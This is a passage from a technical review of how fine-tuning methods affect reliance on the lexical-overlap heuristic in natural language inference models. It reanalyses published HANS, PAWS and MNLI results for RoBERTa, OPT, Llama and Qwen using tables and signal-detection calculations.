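The same settings therefore regularize training differently at different K. In the 60-step run, α stays near one half, so the pull toward the pretrained weights is moderate throughout. In the 1,920-step run, the weights hardly change for the first 900 steps. The penalty then gradually weakens as the model learns the task, and the last few hundred steps are almost ordinary fine-tuning.

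The schedule also reduces the amount of task training, because α scales the updates from the cross-entropy. The 1,920 steps add up to as much task training as 768 ordinary ones. Some of the penalty's apparent effect could therefore come from training less.

### Results with 512 examples per label

Utama and colleagues compared rFT with a simpler way to preserve pretrained weights, freezing the lower layers and training only the rest. They froze the input word vectors and the first 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers. The table gives medians over five training samples. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies in percent.

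| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| rFT | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

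The penalty raises scores on all three challenge tests but lowers them by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. It recovers 69% of what fine-tuning lost on HANS (5.4 of 7.8 points), 34% on PAWS (7.5 of 22.2) and 36% on the Scramble Test (5.3 of 14.6).

The 69% recovery is a small gain in absolute terms, because there was little to recover. Even with rFT, the model answers "entailment" only about 20 percentage points more often when that is right than when it is wrong, compared with 10 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 25 before any training. On PAWS, the F1 of 37.1 is still below the roughly 48 that random guessing would get. The F1 for non-duplicates rises by 13.1 points and the F1 for duplicates by only 0.9, as one would expect if the model labeled fewer pairs as duplicates.

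Freezing works less well. With 6 or 12 layers frozen, HANS accuracy is slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, though PAWS improves. With 18 layers frozen, HANS accuracy reaches 61.6%, higher than with rFT, but MNLI accuracy drops by 7.8 points. Accuracy on the Scramble Test falls to 45.3%, below the 50% a model would get by always choosing one of the test's two labels. This could happen if the model sometimes answers "neutral", which is wrong for every pair in that test.

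These results suggest that the heuristic is not stored in the lower layers, since a model can learn it fully while half of its layers stay frozen. They don't show that small changes to every layer are generally better than large changes to a few. Utama and colleagues report results for only one value of λ and three freezing depths. A fairer test would vary both and compare HANS accuracy at the same MNLI accuracy.

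### Gains and costs at smaller K

The next table shows how much rFT changed median accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of MNLI examples. For each part of HANS, the first figure is for entailments and the second for non-entailments.

| K | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.3 | −9.4 / +32.7 | −9.1 / +8.9 | −2.9 / +15.0 |
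| 32 | −5.6 | −15.3 / +41.3 | −10.1 / +19.1 | −2.6 / +17.2 |
| 64 | −6.4 | −12.0 / +39.1 | −7.3 / +20.3 | −11.7 / +17.8 |
| 128 | −3.7 | −2.5 / +36.3 | +1.2 / +11.5 | −2.9 / +7.8 |
| 256 | −2.4 | −2.4 / +27.3 | −3.4 / +8.5 | −6.5 / +7.8 |
| 512 | −1.6 | −2.7 / +25.6 | −8.7 / +9.8 | −3.2 / +17.9 |

The largest gain is 41.3 points, on the lexical overlap non-entailments at K = 32. Utama and colleagues conclude that the benefit peaks at medium training sizes, which is true of the non-entailments. But at K = 32 the penalty also lowers the score on the lexical overlap entailments by 15.3 points and on MNLI by 5.6. If the two halves of the lexical overlap part count equally, the net gain is 13.0 points at K = 32 and 16.9 at K = 128. The drop on MNLI is also smaller at K = 128.

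Results on the other datasets are similar. At K = 32, the F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS rises by 22.7 points, and accuracy on the Scramble Test rises by 12.0 points on its short pairs and 18.6 on its long ones. Performance on SNLI falls by 5.0 points, and the F1 for duplicates in QQP falls by 3.3. With the smallest training set, however, the F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS falls by 2.6 points.

The peak at medium sizes may come partly from the schedule. By the rough estimate above, the penalty restrains the weights most at K = 64 and 128 and least at K = 16 and 512. MNLI accuracy, which should suffer most where the restraint is strongest, falls most at K = 64 and least at K = 512. The match is imperfect and depends on the assumed ten epochs. Still, the results don't yet show that a penalty is inherently most useful with about a hundred examples, because the same settings probably restrained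 the weights more there.

### Better discrimination or a higher threshold

In every row of that table, accuracy on the non-entailments rises, and in all but one, accuracy on the entailments falls. A model that answered "entailment" less often, without discriminating any better, would show the same pattern. The signal-detection model can distinguish better discrimination from a change of threshold, because a change of threshold alone leaves d′, the measure of discrimination, unchanged. But calculating d′ requires the accuracies themselves, and Utama and colleagues give numbers only for the changes.

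The paper does report that, on the lexical overlap part at K = 512, ordinary fine-tuning brings entailment accuracy to 100% and non-entailment accuracy below 10%. I assume starting values close to these in the first two rows below. For the other two parts, I assume 95% and 15%, which fits an average of about 55%. The fourth column shows what non-entailment accuracy would be if rFT had done nothing but raise the threshold for predicting entailment, by enough to produce the drop in entailment accuracy.

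| Part of HANS | Assumed before (ent. / non-ent.) | With rFT (ent. / non-ent.) | Non-ent. from threshold alone | d′ before | d′ with rFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.5 / 10 | 96.8 / 35.6 | 29 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Lexical overlap | 99.9 / 10 | 97.2 / 35.6 | 46 | 1.81 | 1.54 |
| Constituent | 95 / 15 | 91.8 / 32.9 | 22 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Subsequence | 95 / 15 | 86.3 / 24.8 | 31 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

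In the lexical overlap part, rFT improved discrimination if the fine-tuned model got 99.5% of the entailments right, but worsened it if the model got 99.9% right. Both would round to the published "100%", so we can't tell which happened.

The constituent and subsequence parts are a little more informative. In the constituent part, the gain on the non-entailments is more than five times the loss on the entailments, so for most plausible starting accuracies, the model got better at telling the two apart. In the subsequence part, the model gains 9.8 points on the non-entailments and loses 8.7 on the entailments. If it had started with a strong lean towards "entailment" and some ability to tell the pairs apart, a higher threshold for predicting "entailment" should have been enough to produce a clearer net gain. So the penalty probably did not preserve discrimination there, at least at K = 512.

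Overall accuracy can even rise while discrimination gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penalty makes a model predict entailment less often, raising accuracy on the non-entailments from 7% to 25% and lowering accuracy on the entailments from 99% to 90%. Overall accuracy rises from 53% to 57.5%, but d′ falls from about 0.85 to 0.61. Raising the threshold alone until accuracy on the entailments fell to 90% would have brought accuracy on the non-entailments to about 33%.

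A check that needs little compute would be to raise the ordinary fine-tuned model's threshold for predicting entailment on the HANS pairs until it gets as many entailments right as the rFT model does. If it then also gets as many non-entailments right, changing the threshold can recover whatever the penalty preserved.

### Stopping earlier instead

The simplest way to stay close to the pretrained weights is to stop training sooner. At K = 512, rFT lowers MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, to 82.7%, so a fair comparison would be with an unpenalized model stopped at that accuracy. Utama and colleagues did not report this comparison, but some of their other results are relevant to it.

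Without a penalty, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments had already dropped after one epoch at K = 512. Stopping after four epochs, roughly the amount of task training in the penalized run, should therefore help very little. Stopping within the first epoch might help more, but the experiment has no measurements from before the end of that epoch.

A lower MNLI score also does not by itself bring a better HANS score. Freezing 12 layers (83.5% on MNLI, 54.3% on HANS) and using a classifier head (81.4% on MNLI, 52.6% on HANS) both gave lower MNLI scores than the ordinary prompted model, and neither improved the HANS score. The penalty must therefore do something more specific than slow down learning, although a model whose training is stopped early may behave differently from these two.

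The case for the penalty is weaker at small K. At K = 32, the penalty lowers MNLI accuracy by 5.6 points. That loss is large enough that an intermediate checkpoint from fine-tuning without the penalty might well match the penalized model on both MNLI and HANS.

With the full training set, stopping early would be a mistake. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT-base over 20 epochs on MNLI and QQP. Accuracy on the ordinary test pairs levelled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise found that training BERT-base for more than ten epochs significantly improved its HANS accuracy. A model seems to need many passes to learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, and a few-shot sample contains almost none.

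### Low-rank updates and adapters

Other methods keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of additional ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a correction built from two much thinner matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Adapters are small layers inserted between the existing ones.

LoRA reduces forgetting, but it can also reduce learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base on several tasks in sequence and measured how much accuracy it lost on the earlier ones. The average loss was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% compared with 59.5%), so the model must have learned the tasks less well with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combines LoRA with a penalty that, like EWC's, has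 a separate strength for each weight. This reduced forgetting on all of the paper's datasets, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting remained.

Neither study tested HANS. The older *Generalization in NLI* (2021) did, using adapters trained on all of MNLI, and its results point the other way. RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% on HANS with adapters and 73.1% with full fine-tuning, although the two methods were only about a point apart on MNLI. RoBERTa-large scored 75.9% with adapters and 80.0% with full fine-tuning, with equal MNLI accuracy. The adapter results come from single runs, and HANS scores vary a good deal between runs, but the 16-point gap for RoBERTa-base is unlikely to be due to chance.

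This makes sense if a model trained on enough data can learn to handle the HANS pairs, rather than only retain an ability from pretraining. Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large ends far above its zero-shot score of 62.6%, so training must have either taught it most of its skill on HANS or made latent knowledge usable. Holding the weights near their pretrained values then hinders that training. A penalty is most attractive in the few-shot case, where there are too few data to teach anything better than the heuristic.

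### Averaging the weights after training

Instead of restraining the model during training, one can fine-tune it normally and then move it part of the way back. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, called WiSE-FT, for image models:

θ = (1 − a) × pretrained weights + a × fine-tuned weights

Setting a = 0.5 moves every weight halfway back to its pretrained value. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, and five variants with different kinds of images, the best fixed value of a did at most 0.4 points better than a = 0.5. Averaging requires no further training, so a researcher can try many values of a on one fine-tuned model, whereas each new λ requires a new training run.

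Weight averaging has since worked in other settings. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a language model fine-tuned on mathematics. The averaged model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on a dataset of bird species. On one of its measures, averaging with a = 0.5 raised accuracy on a separate set of birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, and accuracy on the original dataset did not fall (91.1% to 91.5%). The study concludes that specialization "need not be irreversible". Averaging can reverse it, but this does not show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the lost ability, which could have come from the pretrained weights that make up half of the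 average.

Prompt-based fine-tuning suits this method well. The pretrained and fine-tuned models have the same word-prediction layer and label words, so both ends of the line are working NLI models. With a classifier head, the pretrained model would have a random output layer.

Weights interpolated between the pretrained and fine-tuned models may perform poorly, so they need to be tested. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) interpolated between pairs of MNLI models chosen from the five best and five worst on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Models that generalize in the same way tended to be connected by a straight path of low loss, whereas paths between the two kinds passed through a region of higher loss. Averaging a model that follows the heuristic with one that doesn't may therefore produce a model worse than either. But those models were all fully trained.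 A model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples has moved much less from its starting point, and the path back may be smoother. Testing this on HANS would require little more than the saved weights from the existing experiment.

### Penalizing changes in the outputs

A penalty on weights is an indirect way to preserve what a model does, because the distance between two models' weights does not determine how much their answers differ.

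*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) directly compares weight-based methods, though for facts rather than inference. The researchers trained a language model on new facts and measured how well it retained facts it already knew. Accuracy on the known facts peaked at about 93%. With EWC, it ended at 82.6%, and the model learned 94.8% of the new facts. With a stronger EWC penalty, it ended at 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Accuracy on the known facts ended at 83.4% with LoRA in its best setting, and at 80.4% with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

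EWC followed the same pattern as the plain squared penalty in that study. This suggests that RecAdam may not lose much by dropping the Fisher values, at least when, as here, researchers must estimate them from a stand-in for the pretraining data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes the pattern to weight penalties limiting the size of changes everywhere, whether or not those changes interfere with stored knowledge. The study's own method is self-distillation, in which the model learns the new task while learning to match the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself.

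For the cloze prompt, a similar penalty could keep the probabilities of Yes, Maybe and No close to those of the zero-shot model. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The penalty's effect would depend heavily on the sentence pairs it is applied to. On ordinary MNLI pairs, it would mostly oppose learning, because the zero-shot model gets about half of them wrong. On unlabelled high-overlap pairs, it would act where the heuristic causes errors, but it would also preserve the zero-shot model's mistakes, so HANS accuracy could hardly rise much above 62.6%.

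A method that targets the heuristic directly avoids that limit. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych first trained a deliberately biased model whose only input was how the words of the two sentences overlap. They then trained BERT-base on all of MNLI to match the outputs of a normally trained teacher, but lowered the teacher's confidence on pairs that the biased model could already solve. HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Unlike the penalty on weights, this method requires knowing the shortcut in advance. It also needs enough training pairs that overlap alone cannot solve, and a set of 48 or 96 examples may contain too few of them to teach the model anything else.

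## Larger models, larger training sets and newer language models

The evidence that more examples lower HANS accuracy comes from models with at most 355 million parameters, trained on at most 1,536 pairs. Models with several billion parameters, and models trained on all of MNLI, often do considerably better on HANS than RoBERTa-large did with 512 examples per label. But where researchers report accuracy separately for each class, these models still get nearly all the entailments right and about half or more of the non-entailments wrong.

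### From 125 million to 30 billion parameters

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The models share the same pretraining data, so they differ mainly in size. OPT predicts the next word of a text, so the answer comes at the end of the prompt instead of in a blank. The prompt is the premise, the hypothesis and a question mark, and the label words are Yes and No.

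The researchers trained on a total of 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128 MNLI examples, drawing ten different samples of each size. The largest set falls between K = 32 (96 pairs) and K = 64 (192 pairs) in the RoBERTa experiments, where K is the number of examples per label. They left out the neutral pairs, so the model only had to separate entailments from contradictions. They tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS, after preliminary runs showed similar trends on the other parts.

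The smallest OPT models behaved much like RoBERTa-large. More examples raised their MNLI accuracy, but their HANS accuracy stayed low. In the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with the number of examples. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to the small size of RoBERTa-large.

The table shows average accuracy in percent after training on 16 examples. From each run, the researchers chose one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its accuracy on either MNLI or HANS. They published the averages as differences from OPT-30B's scores with 16 examples in the prompt. Each figure below is the rounded sum of a difference and the matching OPT-30B score, so it could be off by about a point. Guessing would score about 50% in every column.

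| Parameters | MNLI, chosen by MNLI | HANS, chosen by MNLI | HANS, chosen by HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 60 | 50 | 51 |
| 350 million | 62 | 50 | 51 |
| 1.3 billion | 66 | 52 | 56 |
| 2.7 billion | 67 | 51 | 55 |
| 6.7 billion | 65 | 60 | 63 |
| 13 billion | 70 | 61 | 65 |
| 30 billion | 65 | 57 | 67 |

When checkpoints are chosen by MNLI accuracy, only the three largest models score clearly above chance on HANS, and the 30-billion-parameter model does worse than the 13-billion one. None of the seven models reaches the 62.6% that RoBERTa-large scored before any fine-tuning, although that figure covers all three parts of HANS.

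### How far the design explains the result

Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS score uses the test to pick the model, so each run's reported score is its highest. For OPT-30B, this raises the average from about 57% to 67%. HANS accuracy fluctuates considerably during training, and in some runs it changed abruptly after about 75 updates. For MNLI, the last checkpoint of a run typically did poorly on HANS, so someone who trained to the end would get a worse model than many of the plots suggest.

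The main-text plots of the effect of more data also use checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy. However, Mosbach and colleagues found the same upward trend in the larger models when they chose checkpoints by MNLI accuracy, so choosing by HANS accuracy inflates the scores but does not create the trend.

Choosing by HANS accuracy also needs little data. For OPT-13B trained on 128 examples, accuracy on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full evaluation set. Anyone who can label 50 such pairs can therefore use the method, though training on those pairs might help more.

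Removing the neutral pairs probably does not explain the good results. Removing them makes the task easier, but it should also make word overlap a better clue to the label. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap, it would raise the share of entailments from 51% to about 86%. Mosbach and colleagues also tried merging the neutral pairs with the contradictions instead, and HANS accuracy then tracked MNLI accuracy even more closely.

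A more serious problem is that runs on more examples also had more updates. Every run lasted 40 epochs with up to 32 examples per update, so a run on 16 examples had at most 40 updates and a run on 128 examples had 160. If some models only change their behavior after about 75 updates, a run on 16 examples ends too early. Part of the benefit of more data in the larger models could therefore come from longer training. Training on 16 examples for 160 updates would test this.

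The experiment also lacks a zero-shot score, so it cannot show whether the larger models' accuracy on HANS fell before it rose. The results also do not separate entailments from non-entailments, so they do not show how strongly the models are biased towards predicting "entailment".

### In-context learning and low-rank updates

The study mainly aimed to compare fine-tuning with in-context learning, which uses the labelled examples as demonstrations in the prompt. In earlier comparisons, in-context learning had done better on tests like HANS, but the prompted models were very large and the fine-tuned ones much smaller.

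Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared when the models were the same size. With 16 MNLI examples in the prompt, OPT-30B averaged 56.7% on HANS, with a best run of 72.3%. Its average after fine-tuning on 16 examples was about the same. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models scored 8 to 9 points higher than the prompted ones. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning because it allows a choice among checkpoints. Still, leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee a good HANS score.

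The researchers tested LoRA on RTE, a small entailment dataset with two labels. With 16 examples, LoRA, which trains only a low-rank correction to the weights, gave very similar results to training all the weights, both on RTE and on HANS. There was therefore no sign that LoRA protects the model from the heuristic, at least with checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy. Prompt-based fine-tuning did better overall than a classifier head, and all three methods improved with model size. Pythia, a second family of models, also improved with size between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

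### Training on all of MNLI

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-large itself does much better on HANS with enough data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports scores for it and three smaller models after training on all of MNLI. The researchers trained each model with a classifier head for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy. The table shows averages over five runs, in percent, with the standard deviation for HANS.

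| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 ± 3.4 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 ± 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 ± 1.6 |

RoBERTa-base scores higher on HANS than BERT-large, although it has about a third as many parameters. It was pretrained on about ten times as much text, so the amount of pretraining seems to matter at least as much as model size. This also complicates the comparison between RoBERTa-large and OPT.

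The improvement depends on the few training pairs that contradict the heuristic. The researchers ranked the non-entailments in MNLI by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. That 6.4% is many thousands of pairs, far more than the few hundred with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap must help too.

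Models also learn these pairs late. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levelled off early, but its accuracy on HANS and on held-out non-entailments with at least 80% overlap kept rising until about the tenth epoch. Its training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

This may explain why full-data results for BERT-base differ so much. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52.4% on HANS, about 10 points lower than in the table. They trained for five epochs with 1,024 examples per update, which works out to about 1,900 updates. That is fewer than the 2,000 planned for learning-rate warmup alone, and far fewer than the roughly 245,000 in the 20-epoch runs. Their RoBERTa-base had more than twice as many updates as their BERT-base and reached 74.5%, so the gap between the two models may partly reflect the training settings.

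Their results for the three parts of HANS show where the improvement occurs. Both models got more than 97% of the entailments right. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailments in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |

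RoBERTa-base has largely stopped following the lexical overlap heuristic, but it still misclassifies most of the pairs that contradict the other two heuristics. A likely reason is that the training data contain few examples that contradict those two. The 20-epoch study found 727 non-entailments in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 85% of them belong to the lexical overlap type, which leaves only about 110 for the other two.

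The same pattern limits what the OPT results can show. Apart from preliminary runs on the other parts, Mosbach and colleagues tested only the lexical overlap part, where RoBERTa-base improved most. Scores in those runs may have changed in the same direction, but they could be much lower.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried several methods that weaken a model's reliance on shortcuts. The method that worked best on HANS gives a simple model only shortcut features, such as word overlap, and reduces how much the main model learns from pairs the simple model can already solve. It also reweights the training pairs. HANS accuracy rose to 65.0% for BERT-base and 78.6% for RoBERTa-base, but the two models still reached only 19.3% and 39.8% on the subsequence non-entailments.

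In the 20-epoch study, adding related training data improved HANS accuracy for BERT-base but not for the two RoBERTa models. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2% when SNLI, QQP and PAWS were added to MNLI. Nearly all of the gain was in the lexical overlap part, and accuracy on the subsequence part stayed at about 53%.

The improvement with full training data does not clearly extend to question pairs either. After training on all of QQP, RoBERTa-large averaged only 39.5% accuracy on PAWS, and BERT-base reached 36.1%. About 28% of the pairs in this version of PAWS are paraphrases. The low accuracy may be partly because PAWS is harder to learn than HANS. When *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each dataset, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on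 PAWS. PAWS examples average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex syntax.

### Does accuracy fall and then recover?

For RoBERTa-large, the results suggest a curve that falls and later rises:

| MNLI training pairs | HANS, prompt | HANS, classifier head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | about 50 |
| 1,536 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| About 393,000 | – | 77.1 |

The prompted model loses accuracy between 0 and 1,536 training pairs, but the recovery comes from the model with a classifier head, which gains accuracy somewhere between 1,536 and 393,000 pairs. The two methods score within about two points of each other at 1,536 pairs, so a prompted model would probably recover too. Following one method from zero examples to the full dataset would settle the question.

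Adding about 100 hand-made pairs improved BERT's accuracy on one construction. A random sample of MNLI would need about 54,000 pairs to include 100 that contradict the heuristic if MNLI has 727 of them, or about 150,000 by McCoy and colleagues' count of 261. (The counts probably differ because the researchers split and match words differently.) As a rough estimate, a noticeable recovery might therefore need tens of thousands of ordinary training pairs, although pairs with incomplete overlap could lower that number, and the number of epochs would also matter.

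Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, come closest to testing the sizes in between. They trained Llama-2-7B with a classifier head on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 and 391,722 MNLI examples, and left one version without this training. They then trained each of the six models on another 18,020 to 73,080 examples, either from MNLI or written by another Llama-2 model. They expected the model-written examples to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

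The paper shows the HANS scores only in plots. Its text reports that the expected pattern appeared clearly only for the model that started with 20,000 examples. The model trained on the full dataset also lost a fair amount of HANS accuracy, but not steadily. In most settings, real MNLI examples helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than model-written ones. These results do not fit a simple rule that more training always strengthens the heuristic. They also do not test whether the models lost an earlier ability, since the models had a classifier head.

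One of their control experiments shows that further training can bring the heuristic back. The researchers built a training set in which every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. During training on this set, accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS fell towards zero, even in models already trained on MNLI. The set is an extreme case, since by Zhang and Pavlick's count only 1.6% of the entailments in ordinary MNLI have complete overlap. But the result suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters can return to the heuristic if overlap consistently predicts entailment in the new examples.

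### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 after 1,000 examples

The most recent few-shot results are for two language models about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples, about two thirds as many as in the largest training set in the RoBERTa experiments. They treated neutral and contradiction as one label. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Advice in the input" and "advice in the loss" are two ways of adding written guidance about the task during training.

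| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Advice in the input | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Advice in the loss | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Advice in the input | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 71.5 |
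| Qwen 2.5 7B | Advice in the loss | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 74.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models still label most non-entailment pairs in HANS as entailment, though the heuristics are far weaker than in RoBERTa-large. LLaMA answers "entailment" about 39 percentage points more often on entailment pairs than on non-entailment pairs, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa-large at K = 512. LLaMA therefore distinguishes the two kinds of pair fairly well, but its threshold for answering "entailment" is too low.

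The study reports no HANS scores from before fine-tuning, so its results show that the heuristics are present afterward, but not that fine-tuning brought them back. LLaMA could have started above 69.6% and lost accuracy, as RoBERTa-large did, or started below it and improved.

The written advice comes in two versions. The good advice tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment merely because the words match. The bad advice tells it to do exactly what the heuristics do. For each training pair, the method computes the loss on the correct answer three times: without advice (L₀), with the good advice in front (L₊) and with the bad advice in front (L₋). It then combines them:

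L = L₀ + λ (L₊ − γ L₋)

Here γ is 0.1, and the researchers tried 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for λ. If the three losses were, to invent some numbers, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and λ were 0.5, the total would be 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.375. Training lowers the total by making the correct answer more likely without advice and with the good advice, and less likely with the bad advice. The test prompts contain no advice, so any benefit must come from changes to the model.

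The last term doesn't match the heuristics exactly. If an entailed hypothesis repeats words from the premise, the bad advice leads to the correct answer, but the loss still pushes the model away from that answer. The term therefore teaches the model to do worse whenever it sees the bad advice, not specifically to recognize when shared words are misleading. The method did much better on an artificial arithmetic task in which two rules fit every training example equally well. Telling LLaMA to use the first number raised its accuracy on that task from 65.3% to 96.3%.

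On HANS, the new loss raises accuracy on non-entailments by 8.3 points for LLaMA and 5.2 for Qwen. A higher decision threshold could account for most or all of this gain. Under the signal-detection model, if the ordinary LLaMA model's threshold rose enough to lower its accuracy on entailments from 99.9% to 98.7%, its accuracy on non-entailments would rise to about 72%, well above the measured 47.5%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 48%, close to the measured 50.3%.

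The estimate for LLaMA is fragile because it depends on differences between accuracies very close to 100%. But even if the ordinary model had got only 99.5% of the entailments right, a higher threshold would have raised its accuracy on non-entailments to about 53%. The results therefore provide no evidence that the advice helped LLaMA distinguish entailments from non-entailments. The advice still has a practical benefit, since the researchers did not use HANS to set a threshold or choose a checkpoint.

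### Recent models without fine-tuning

Testing whether fine-tuning lowers the HANS accuracy of such models requires knowing their scores beforehand. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on HANS. All were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. With no examples in the prompt, all six did rather poorly. One example improved accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Larger models generally did better.

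Llama 3.1 8B may have done poorly because of the answer format, so this result does not necessarily mean that it had little accuracy on HANS to lose. The researchers listed the possible answers as lettered choices and compared the probabilities of the letters, a format that a base model may not follow until it is given an example. Megatron-Turing NLG had similar trouble without demonstrations. The HANS scores are also hard to compare with those of the fine-tuned LLaMA model, because Madaan and colleagues give them only in a plot and do not split them into entailments and non-entailments.

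They also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS during training, while the 70B model soon outperformed it on most benchmarks. The finished Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen far more text, did better than the 8B model trained from scratch. This fits the results for RoBERTa, where more pretraining also went with better performance on HANS. Leaked test data are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers found almost no HANS examples in the pretraining data.

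Mosbach and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS when given solved examples in the prompt. RoBERTa-large, trained on all of MNLI, reached about the same HANS score with a tiny fraction of the parameters.

Newer models can still benefit from shortcuts in MNLI without being trained on it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from test pairs, which often leaves a person unable to determine the label, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. Systems that answered directly, including Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o, kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models.

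The researchers also collected 368 new pairs that the models could not have seen in pretraining. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new pairs written in MNLI's style than on new pairs written without its usual clues, so memorized test items cannot explain the result. These clues are mainly words in the hypothesis, such as negations, rather than words shared with the premise, so the finding does not show that the models follow the overlap heuristic. It does mean that a high MNLI score is still weak evidence that a model compares the meanings of the two sentences.

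Shifted thresholds also remain a problem in current models. With the nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% of the original pairs. On its raw answers, the model kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest, it kept 49%.
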